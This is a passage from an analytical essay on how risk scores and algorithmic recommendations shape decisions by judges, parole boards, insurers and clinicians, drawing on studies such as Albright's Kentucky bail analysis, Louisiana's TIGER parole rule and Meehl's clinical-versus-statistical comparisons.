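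Standard levels would answer Scurich's complaint that nobody agrees on the words, but they wouldn't stop jurors from reducing five levels to "low" and "high", as jurors seemed to do with four. Once a court attaches a consequence to a level, it is again judging which errors are worse.

### When wording makes no difference

Some reformers hope courts will release more people if reports give the chance of success instead of failure, as the PSA handout in Fresno does. Earlier research gave them some reason to expect an effect. Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, cite a study in which people were more willing to commit someone described as 26 percent likely to be violent than someone described as 74 percent likely to be nonviolent. They also cite evidence that "1 in 10" sounds riskier than "10 percent", probably because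 it is easier to picture.

In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) had 246 people who work in pretrial courts read about a person charged with an offense and recommend release with or without conditions. Overall, their recommendations did not depend on whether the report gave the chance of success or failure, or on whether it used probabilities or frequencies. Zottola and colleagues conclude that the findings don't support rewording reports to increase their effect on recommendations.

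| Experiment | Participants | Wording compared | Decision | Effect of wording on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss and colleagues | Mock jurors | Words or numbers | Confinement after a sentence | More commitments at higher risk, with words only |
| Batastini and colleagues | 155 former jurors | With or without a reoffending rate | Sentence and release | None found |
| *Communicating violence risk* | 403 judges | Category, probability or frequency | Psychiatric commitment | No format led to stricter rulings |
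| Zottola and colleagues | 246 pretrial court workers | Success or failure; probability or frequency | Release with or without conditions | None overall |

The pretrial experiment compared one kind of number with another, so it doesn't contradict the finding that words and numbers affect jurors differently. Its participants also work in pretrial courts, and people with their own habits for handling such cases may pay less attention to phrasing than jurors who have never seen a risk score.

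The effect of wording also depends on the kind of decision being made. A hearing on a "sexually violent predator" depends largely on whether the man will offend again, so a juror who thinks he is riskier has a direct reason to confine him. A sentence also depends on what the defendant did. Hardly anyone in the juvenile experiment wanted to lock up a boy for failing a marijuana test, so a label could make little difference.

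*Justice at Risk?* (De Beuf, van Es and colleagues, 2025) tested whether describing a defendant as low or high risk affects judgments of guilt, which it shouldn't. In Belgium and the Netherlands, the people who decide on guilt may already have seen a risk assessment. Across three experiments with 679 students and potential jurors, the description did not change the share of guilty verdicts, but participants found the defendant's claim of innocence more credible when he was described as low risk.

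The judges' survey tested for stricter rulings, so it could also have missed changes that cancelled out, as they did in Dane County. The Krauss experiment tested whether verdicts varied with the level of risk.

In the pretrial experiment, participants recommended conditions more often for high-risk than for low-risk defendants when the defendant was white, but not when he was Black. Rewording a score can't do much if people ignore it, so before a court redesigns its reports, it should find out which defendants' scores its staff are using.

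### Adding a recommendation in Kentucky

Recommendations usually arrive together with scores, so it is hard to tell which of them changed a decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found an exception in Kentucky's bail system. Within a day of a person's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer phoned a judge to describe the case. The officer could say whether the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again was low, moderate or high, but did not give the points behind that rating.

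Under the scoring system listed in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a defendant with another case pending (7 points), a misdemeanor conviction (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no verified local address (2) scored 13, the highest score that still counted as "moderate". If he also couldn't show means of support, he scored 14 and was "high risk".

In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for every defendant labeled low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

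The law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, meaning those with scores below 14. About 90 percent of defendants were in this group, but judges had released only 32 percent of defendants without money bail before the law. Albright calculates that a recommendation designed to match existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

If a recommendation affects judges only by informing them about risk, this one should have done nothing, because they could already hear the label it was based on. It could still matter by changing who gets the blame. In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

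$$q \times D < p \times B.$$

Let $p$ be the chance that a defendant released without bail will miss court or be arrested, and $B$ the blame the judge will face if he does. Let $q$ be the chance that bail will leave him in jail, and $D$ the criticism the judge will face for jailing him. The judge sets bail when $p \times B$ is greater than $q \times D$. Suppose $q \times D$ is 1 and $B$ is 5. The judge will then set bail for anyone whose risk is above 20 percent. If half the blame shifts to the law, $B$ falls to 2.5 and the cutoff rises to 40 percent. The judge will now release a defendant with a 30 percent risk without bail, but would have set bail for the same defendant before.

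Albright compared about 131,000 decisions from before and after the law. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, from a starting rate of 31 percent. But the law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the rise could be due to judges hearing the label more often.

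To estimate the recommendation's effect, Albright looked at defendants near the cutoffs. After the law, those just below the "high" cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because the labels differed and people just above the cutoff more often had felony convictions. The recommendation could therefore have added at most 6.2 points.

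The recommendation was the same for "low" and "moderate" defendants, so the boundary between them shows how often judges had used the labels before the law. The gap in release without bail at that boundary was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had been considering the labels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the 20 percent in which they had not, Albright estimates that the recommendation added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. This is a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent, because 16 percent of defendants just above the "high" cutoff were released without bail.

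The 9.9-point gap is also evidence that a label can affect real decisions, since defendants just above and just below that boundary could have nearly the same record.

The clearest evidence that the recommendation had its own effect comes from people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk points. Judges could see without a label that these people were low risk, yet the share released without money bail rose from 66 percent to about 81 percent.

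This shows that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but it does not show that concern about blame was the reason. The advice came from the legislature, and a judge might follow it out of respect for the law or to avoid having to give a reason for departing from it. A recommendation from a software company might have less influence. The period before the law also lasted less than three months, so the estimates from it are imprecise.

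Two other cases suggest that recommendations affect decisions. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines in which officials sometimes miscalculated, and the recommendations that were too high or too low as a result still affected sentences. At Immigration and Customs Enforcement, release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

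Changing the bail decision may not reduce jail populations much. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that Kentucky's reform, like Virginia's, had little or no effect on incarceration rates. This finding and Albright's can both be true, partly because some defendants would have paid the bail and gone home anyway. Albright also studied only each defendant's first bail decision, and left out offenses for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests.

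### Describing a risk or prescribing a response

A tool can give a warning without advising the reader what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam et al., 2022) compared such warnings with direct advice. Clinicians and laypeople read about men in mental health emergencies and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Some received advice from a biased model that favored sending the police more often when the man was Black or Muslim.

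Without advice, neither clinicians nor laypeople showed bias against Black or Muslim men when deciding whether to send the police. Both groups became more likely to send the police to these men when the model recommended a response, but their decisions stayed unbiased when it only flagged a risk of violence.

The flag did better here because the participants, unlike the model, were unbiased. Kentucky's legislature, by contrast, wanted to move judges away from their existing practice, and a flag might have been too weak to do that. A hospital or court that is unsure of its tool has good reason to describe the risk without prescribing a response, but people will probably also follow the tool less when it is right.

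The effect of a recommendation may also depend on who receives it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), McLaughlin and Spiess model decision-makers whose preferences, as well as beliefs, change when they receive advice. Their model predicts a stronger effect on people with less experience or less information about the case. A new pretrial officer with a one-page file would then be more affected than a veteran who had interviewed the defendant.

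### Calling the source "AI", "algorithm" or "expert"

Labeling the source of advice differently can change people's opinion of the advice without changing how far they follow it. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

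Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate in both groups, whichever source the researchers had named, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI apparently gave them little protection.

Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, found that the term used for a system changed how complex laypeople thought it was and how much they trusted it. These were ratings, though, and the X-ray experiment gives reason not to treat ratings as a measure of influence. A court that started calling its points table a "checklist" instead of an "algorithm" might receive fewer complaints while its judges followed the score exactly as before.

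## Rules, targets and liability that make a score hard to refuse

People sometimes follow a score they think is wrong because the rules forbid them to refuse it or make refusing hard. Louisiana's parole board can't consider a prisoner unless his score is low, whatever its members think of the tool. Other officials are allowed to depart from a score, but they might then miss a target, have to write a justification or take the blame for a bad outcome. Some pretrial officers respond to these pressures by changing the score.

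### A label that decides who gets a hearing

Louisiana scores its prisoners with a tool called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. According to ProPublica, the state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. They wanted to identify the prisoners who most needed addiction counseling, therapy or job training, so a high score was a reason to give someone more help.

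Since August 2024, a law passed that year has limited parole hearings to prisoners whose scores label them "low risk". About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, are labeled moderate or high risk, although some of them wouldn't have qualified for parole anyway. Seven national experts said that no other state uses scores to rule out so many prisoners automatically.

The tool already played a part in parole before the law existed. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article promoting TIGER, describes the score as a guide to who should be released. In 2016 Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, used a low score to help free Andrew Hundley, who had received a life sentence for murder at 15. But the board could still weigh a score against everything else it heard.

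TIGER bases a prisoner's score mostly on his past, including his crimes, work history, age at first arrest and any earlier parole that the state revoked. It gives no credit for anything he does in prison to rehabilitate himself. Sonja Starr, a law professor, told ProPublica that the law may be unconstitutional because it appears to make sentences harsher after the fact.

Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, officials wrote that his moderate risk score made him ineligible for parole. He had once violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations weigh heavily in the score. He says officials told him he could do nothing to change it.

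Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record when he went before the board in 2021. His warden praised his work in prison, a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. Many people with a moderate score will never reoffend, so his success doesn't prove that the score was wrong. But the board can no longer hear evidence like the warden's praise for anyone with his score.

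A later ProPublica analysis found that the board held 1,785 hearings and paroled 858 people in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024. In his first two years, it held 714 hearings and paroled 185 people. At the earlier approval rate of 48 percent, those 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. The fall in releases therefore reflects both fewer hearings and a stricter board.

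TIGER scores account for only part of the fall in hearings. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board canceled at least 70 hearings because of a prisoner's score, a count that excludes prisoners who never got a date. The new law also requires a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one. The board's executive director says a 2017 reform had already led to the release of many nonviolent prisoners, leaving fewer candidates and more complex cases.

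### Targets that tie staff to an estimate

An employer can also make a tool's output hard to refuse by judging staff on how closely they match it. Families of patients accuse UnitedHealth, an American insurer, of doing this with nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need after a hospital stay. The tool compares each new patient with about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at 91. The insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

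Managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days, according to a report by the health news site STAT cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's own doctor thought.

One percent of a 20-day estimate is less than five hours, so a target for each patient would leave almost no room for judgment. If the target applied to a whole caseload, an employee with 30 such patients would have six extra days to share among them, which is less than one patient who needed another week would use. To meet the target, she could end up enforcing an estimate she thought was wrong for that patient.

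UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, a spokesman for naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, calls it a guide to the care a patient may need. He says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

Both sides could be partly right, because a physician might sign every denial while the staff who recommend an end date work toward the tool's estimate. The records on staff targets matter because the case now depends on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

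The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who recommend care. UnitedHealth must also hand over documents on whether it designed its nH Predict tool to replace physicians, but it can keep the source code private. The company had argued that questions about the tool's development rested on a "faulty premise" because the tool doesn't decide coverage, a dispute the magistrate judge left for later.

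No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise, and none has certified a class of patients. At a September 1 hearing, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the families until October 14 to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

The families' claim that nH Predict has a "90 percent error rate" is misleading. The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint says only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

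The court's order also cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This increase is more troubling, though the finding doesn't separate the effect of nH Predict from that of naviHealth's other practices. A law requiring a person to review each denial wouldn't remove the pressure if the reviewer had to meet the same target.

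### Reasons for departing but not for following

Some institutions let people depart from a score but make them explain why. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, many of them the officers who calculate bail scores and report them to judges. In Virginia, an officer has to write a short paragraph to justify overriding the tool's recommendation, but can follow it without explanation.

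Even a small amount of paperwork can make an officer follow a recommendation that she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose she would spend an hour of her time to turn a wrong decision into a right one, and an override takes 20 minutes to write up. If $p$ is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, overriding is worth the trouble when

$$60p - 20 > 60(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

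Because of the paperwork, she follows the recommendation even when she thinks it has a 60 percent chance of being wrong. She would otherwise override it whenever $p$ was above one half.

Virginia's guidelines also tell officers not to override more than 15 percent of recommendations. A cap like this helps some officers and hinders others. Suppose two officers, like the two judges in the earlier example, each override 30 of 100 recommendations from a tool that is right 80 times.

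| | Correct overrides out of 30 | Right decisions with 30 overrides | Right decisions with 15 overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better officer | 20 | 90 | 85 |
| Worse officer | 6 | 62 | 71 |

The last column assumes that the cap cuts good and bad overrides equally. If having to justify an override makes officers drop their weakest ones first, both could do better than the column shows. A written reason also gives a judge or defense lawyer something to challenge. But officers can avoid the cap by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court without recording an override, and the official override rate then doesn't include their disagreement.

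### Who gets the blame

Albright's explanation for Kentucky, that a recommendation can shift blame away from a judge, fits what some officials say in interviews. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024). Many feared the publicity if a person they released hurt someone, but they faced no similar scrutiny for detaining a person who would have done no harm.

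This kind of blame encourages caution, so it can also lead people to go against a score. One pretrial officer told Riley that they would recommend against bond for a person charged with rape even if the tool recommended release. If the judge released the person anyway, nobody could blame the pretrial agency. Another agency states on every report that the recommendation is automatic and doesn't reflect its staff's opinions. It added this disclaimer after prosecutors had made officers feel personally to blame for the tool's recommendations.

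The judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected detention recommendations far more often than release recommendations, so fear of blame can't be the main influence on them, though it may affect serious or highly publicized cases.

Doctors may worry that a patient's lawyer will point to an alert they dismissed. Some scholars argue that doctors should bear full liability for decisions made with AI, because this will keep them careful. Liu and Wu tested how different ways of assigning responsibility affect diagnosis in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, a randomized trial published in July 2026. The final analysis included 96 licensed physicians, 24 in each of four groups.

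Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and rationale for each case and could revise the first answer if the two diagnoses differed. Three groups read statements dividing responsibility between the physician and the AI's developers. In the "dynamic" group, the prompts about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

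| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference to their accuracy. The confidence interval runs from about 9 points worse than the control group to 10 points better, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The lower accuracy among physicians with equal responsibility could be due to chance, but their confidence clearly matched their accuracy less well.

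Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the other groups. But the equal group ended with the lowest accuracy and the dynamic group with the highest.

The trial is weak evidence about legal liability, because the patients were fictional and nobody could sue the physicians. The groups also saw different prompts before giving their final answers, so the dynamic group may have done better because its members were prompted to look again, regardless of who was responsible. The confidence gap of 0.040 is surprisingly small for a test of only ten cases, another reason to wait for a larger trial.

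### The score as a public justification

Judges can also use a score to defend a decision to other people. Most hearings Esthappan watched began with the judge announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. One judge admitted citing the score when a victim wanted the defendant in jail and the judge intended to release him. The score may have influenced the decision, if the judge would not have dared to release the defendant without it, or it may only have made the release easier to explain.

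The judges relied on scores more when they had little time or information. One described running into court unprepared, opening a file and going straight to the number. Another found very high and very low scores useful but saw little value in middling ones.

The judges set a score aside when it conflicted with their view of the case. One judge dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal record. The same judge later detained a man despite his low score because he had an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold more ammunition than usual. Both decisions may have been sensible, since the score left out the weapon and may have given too much weight to old convictions. But a judge who cites the score only when it supports her decision will seem more consistent than she is.

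Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to justify punishment. The interviews are better evidence of selective use than of punishment, because one judge who cited a score against a victim's wishes was being lenient. Esthappan also acknowledges that judges' own accounts can't establish how scores affect who is released.

### Changing the score before the judge sees it

Some people who prepare scores have found ways to avoid an unwelcome result. One officer told Riley about changing the answers on employment and drug history, when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, to see whether the recommendation would change. Usually it didn't, but in a few cases it did, and the officer sometimes kept the new answer.

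When scoring a defendant, an officer can use vague definitions to choose the more convenient answer without clearly breaking a rule. Two officers in the same Virginia agency disagreed about whether a defendant needed 20 or 30 hours of work a week to count as employed. The state's manual lists past drug treatment as a possible sign of drug abuse without saying how far back to look.

Riley didn't measure how often officers alter scores, and she found some of her interviewees through other participants' referrals, so her findings can't show how common the practice is. But even occasional changes complicate the evidence on judges. A judge who follows an altered recommendation is following the officer, although the record shows agreement with the tool. If the officer's changes were good, a later study would also credit the tool for the officer's judgment.

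Kentucky has reduced this kind of discretion by calculating scores in state-run call centers, with a tool that doesn't require an interview. Its officers still write reports on defendants' finances and past conduct, and can use these reports to persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation.

### The case for binding rules

A binding rule treats people with the same score alike. Louisiana assigns board members to parole cases at random, yet two of Landry's appointees voted for release in about 21 percent of cases, while the chair did so nearly twice as often. A prisoner's chances therefore depend partly on who is on his panel. Rhett Covington, a senior corrections official, told LSU that before TIGER, officers had only their experience and "the biases that came along with that" to go on.

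A rule can also prevent bad exceptions. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse when they departed from the algorithm's ranking. In New York, judges released Black defendants less often than white ones when the tool recommended release for both. One of Riley's officers opposed all overrides because she believed the tool worked best when used as designed.

This defense depends on how good the score is. LSU claims that TIGER is at least 80 percent accurate, compared with 62 percent for the state's previous tool. It also reports that 42 percent of parolees returned to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would be right 58 percent of the time. Accuracy of 80 percent would be a real improvement, but LSU doesn't explain how it measured accuracy. Even an accurate score could be improved by also counting what people did in prison.

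A parole board can also apply a rule consistently to facts that reflect unequal treatment. Megan Stevenson, whose research found that judges often departed from Virginia's sentencing tool, told ProPublica that counting past employment makes poor people less eligible for parole than wealthier people. Police arrest Black people for drug offenses more often than white people, though both groups use drugs at similar rates, so a score that counts drug convictions can repeat that difference even if the board is unbiased.

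Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote Louisiana's law, argued that hopeless applications were delaying deserving ones. ProPublica points out that the board was already hearing 40 percent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. That weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because a board that hears fewer cases could still have a backlog.

The law professor Christopher Slobogin defends a less rigid kind of rule, which makes the score the starting point and allows departures for good reasons. Louisiana's rule allows no departures for a prisoner like Alexander, but the board can still refuse parole to anyone with a low score. The law also requires a unanimous vote for parole, so a single panel member can block a low-risk prisoner's release.

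## When a score deserves to be trusted as an expert

Slobogin, in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, argues that judges should normally follow a well-tested risk score when they decide whom to hold before trial. His proposal would give a score more authority than most expert witnesses have. American courts once presumed that psychiatrists could predict violence, and critics asked for proof that the predictions were any good. It is fair to ask for the same proof from scores. A score can provide it by predicting better than the people who would otherwise decide, in the place where the score is used. Even then, it deserves deference only about the facts it takes into account.

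### Psychiatrists as experts on danger

In the early 1970s, American courts relied on psychiatrists to say whether a person was dangerous enough to confine in a mental hospital. Ennis and Litwack (1974), in *Psychiatry and the Presumption of Expertise*, argued that courts presumed an expertise that nobody had shown to exist. They found psychiatric judgments lacking in both reliability (whether two psychiatrists who see the same patient reach the same conclusion) and validity (whether the conclusion is correct). They recommended that courts stop accepting psychiatrists as expert witnesses in commitment hearings.

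The U.S. Supreme Court faced the same criticism nine years later in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. To sentence him to death, the jury also had to find a probability that he would commit more violence and remain a threat to society. John Holbrook and James Grigson, two psychiatrists who had never examined him, testified about a hypothetical man with his history. Grigson put the chance of future violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". Barefoot's four earlier convictions were for nonviolent drug and gun possession offenses.

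The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that about two out of three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence were wrong. The majority allowed the testimony anyway. Justice Byron White wrote that courts already predict behavior when they set bail, sentence defendants and grant parole, and that if jurors may predict danger unaided, they may also hear doctors' opinions. The ordinary rules of evidence admit relevant testimony and let the jury weigh it after hearing cross-examination and opposing witnesses. White also noted that some psychiatrists disagreed with the association, and that even the association did not claim such predictions were always wrong, "only most of the time".

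Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, doubted that cross-examination could expose the flaws in a prediction based on a doctor's intuition. He thought opposing witnesses wouldn't help much either, because no reputable psychiatrist would promise that Barefoot would be harmless. The jury would have to weigh one expert's claim to know what Barefoot would do against another's testimony that nobody could know.

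The trial itself supports Blackmun. According to the Supreme Court opinions, Barefoot's lawyer asked Holbrook and Grigson about studies that found such predictions unreliable. Holbrook said he disagreed with the studies. Grigson said that only a "small minority group" of psychiatrists accepted their conclusions, and that the American Psychiatric Association did not. The defense called no expert of its own. The association later said the opposite in its brief, but the jury had already sentenced Barefoot to death after deliberating for an hour. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls the ruling the most roundly criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history.

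Blackmun's argument is weaker where he quotes Ennis and Litwack's remark that nobody could call a judgment expert if it was less accurate than the flip of a coin. A psychiatrist who is wrong in two out of three predictions of violence may still be doing much better than a coin. If 10 of 100 prisoners will be violent, a coin would pick out about 50 of the 100, and only about 5 of those would be violent, so about nine in ten of its predictions of violence would be wrong.

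By Blackmun's measure, the PSA's violence flag would do worse than the psychiatrists, since 87 percent of the people it flagged in New Mexico had no new violent offense on record. Both error rates depend on how common violence is in the group. That doesn't excuse Grigson, who claimed to be certain, but it means researchers have to compare two ways of making predictions about the same people to find out whether anyone has expertise.

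### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl had already made that comparison in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected about 20 studies in which a formula and a human judge predicted the same outcomes. In one of them, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favorable facts applied to each Illinois prisoner who came up for parole. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than this crude count but failure much worse, and they left many cases undecided.

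Later research had similar results. Pollock reports in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* that no more than 5 percent of the 136 studies in one review found the clinician more accurate than the formula. In many of the others, the two did about equally well, so it is safer to say that formulas usually match or beat clinicians than that they always win.

A formula has the advantage of always giving the same answer to the same facts, while a person's answer may change with fatigue or the last case she heard. People also seldom find out whether they were right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which laypeople did relatively well against COMPAS, but the laypeople were told after each prediction whether it was correct. In studies without that feedback, people did considerably worse. Bail judges rarely get such prompt or complete feedback.

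A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, compared judges' release decisions with an algorithm's predictions. Judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk of misconduct nearly as often as those with a 48 percent risk. In simulations, the algorithm could have reduced misconduct, mainly missed hearings, by up to 24.7 percent, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent. The algorithm was a machine-learning model, so the result doesn't show that a short points table would do as well.

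Rambachan reanalyzed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases where they made those mistakes improved the results. Letting it decide every case improved or worsened them, depending on how one weighed needless jailing against misconduct.

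Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) argued in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that formulas should be improved because they work. The paper opens with the decisions of Pennsylvania's parole board, which later adopted a forecasting system based on machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify no other such system in real use for criminal risk assessment.

By then, criticism of psychiatrists was being used to argue for scores. Blackmun wrote in his dissent that statistical prediction was clearly more reliable than clinical prediction and that anyone could do it. Gottfredson and Moriarty, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, cite Ennis and Litwack's article as evidence that statistical devices outperform psychiatrists. But Ennis and Litwack had recommended that courts stop presuming psychiatrists were experts, not that they start presuming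 it of scores.

Psychiatrists' poor record and the general success of formulas don't show that a particular county's tool predicts well there. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence can't yet establish with confidence which tools are most reliable, or how they would perform outside the places where researchers studied them. A company that wants courts to defer to its score therefore has to answer Ennis and Litwack's question about its own product.

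### What a judge or patient can check

A judge usually can't evaluate a statistical model herself, just as a juror can't evaluate psychiatry. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman identified five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to choose between experts, and each has a counterpart for a score.

| Goldman's evidence | For a human expert | For a risk score |
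|---|---|---|
| Arguments | How well she defends her view against a rival | The formula and the reasons for it, if the developer publishes them |
| Agreement | Whether other experts share her view | Whether other tools give a similar result |
| Appraisal by other experts | Degrees, licenses and reputation | Independent validation studies |
| Interests and biases | Who pays her and what she stands to gain | Who sells the tool and who chose the tests |
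| Track record | How often she has been right | What happened to earlier people with the same score |

The reasons for a score are easy to obtain for the PSA, whose points fit in one table, and harder to obtain for COMPAS, whose maker provides little documentation. Even with a published formula, a defense lawyer who wants to know why an old conviction matters so much needs a witness who can answer for the people who built the score.

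Agreement between sources can mislead. Goldman pointed out that a hundred followers who repeat their leader's opinion add no support for it, because they haven't checked it independently. Two risk tools may likewise agree because they both draw on the same arrest record, and if that record is wrong, both scores will be wrong.

Outside appraisals of a score should be weighed alongside the seller's interests, because a favorable study is weaker evidence when the seller controls what others may see. Outsiders may also be unable to see the developer's own evidence. A judge let Workday, for example, withhold its bias tests from the applicants suing it.

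Goldman thought track records were especially promising, because a layperson can often check a prediction that she couldn't have made. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. A judge who knows no statistics can understand that 51.5 percent of people with the highest failure-to-appear score in New Mexico missed court. But she would still need the figure for her own county, and that figure would leave out everyone judges kept in jail.

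Barefoot's jury had almost none of this. Grigson told the jurors that he had examined between 30,000 and 40,000 people, which established his experience but not how often his predictions came true. A good score can come with a record of how accurate its predictions have been, and that record is the best reason to treat it as an expert.

A patient is less able than a judge to check a score. She may not know that the hospital has scored her, and the hospital holds the outcomes of earlier patients. She can ask her doctor how many people with her score became ill at this hospital and whether anyone independent has checked. If the doctor can't find out, her trust in the doctor is almost her only reason to trust the score.

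### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A judge who trusts a score still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an instruction from a legitimate authority replaces some of a person's own reasons rather than being added to them. In his view, an authority is normally legitimate if following it would help the person act on the reasons that apply to her better than deciding for herself would. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from actions to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012).

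The argument for letting a score replace one's own opinion is strongest for people who can't tell when the score is wrong. The weaker judge in the earlier example would have made 18 fewer mistakes in 100 cases if he had done this.

Replacement also prevents double counting. In the earlier pneumonia example, if the radiologist had replaced her own reading of the shadow on the X-ray with the software's estimate, she would have stayed at the correct 25 percent instead of reaching 50.

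The right answer changes if she has information the software lacks. Suppose the patient has a fever, which is twice as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, whatever the X-ray looks like.

| How she uses the software | Odds of pneumonia | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts its estimate and ignores the fever | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Adopts its estimate and then adds the fever | 6 to 9 | 40% |
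| Counts the shadow twice and adds the fever | 18 to 9 | 67% |

She should reach 40 percent. The software's estimate should replace her opinion about the shadow but not what she knows about the fever. Raz's theory allows this, because he said an authority replaces only some of a person's reasons, roughly those it was supposed to take into account.

Jennifer Lackey, a critic of the replacement view, treats experts as advisers whose word is strong evidence but never the only evidence. She objects that a person who has set aside all her own reasons can't recognize when an authority says something outrageous. People who use scores need to be able to recognize an outrageous score. If a clerk mistakenly enters another man's criminal record for a 60-year-old who has none, the formula will still produce a score, and someone has to notice that it's too high.

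Philosophers also disagree about whether software can be an authority in this sense. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that software can't be an expert, because expertise requires understanding, which accurate predictions don't supply. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Hauswald is more willing to count AI systems as authorities, even though they may have no beliefs or intentions to communicate.

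This dispute should have little effect on how much weight a judge gives a points table. People are right to rely on a thermometer, although it doesn't understand fever. But a formula will score anybody whose facts fit the form, so somebody else has to recognize the exceptions. For example, a doctor's understanding may help her notice that a patient is unlike anyone she has treated before.

### When to override

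Meehl gave the standard example of an exception. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the movies tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for the injury.

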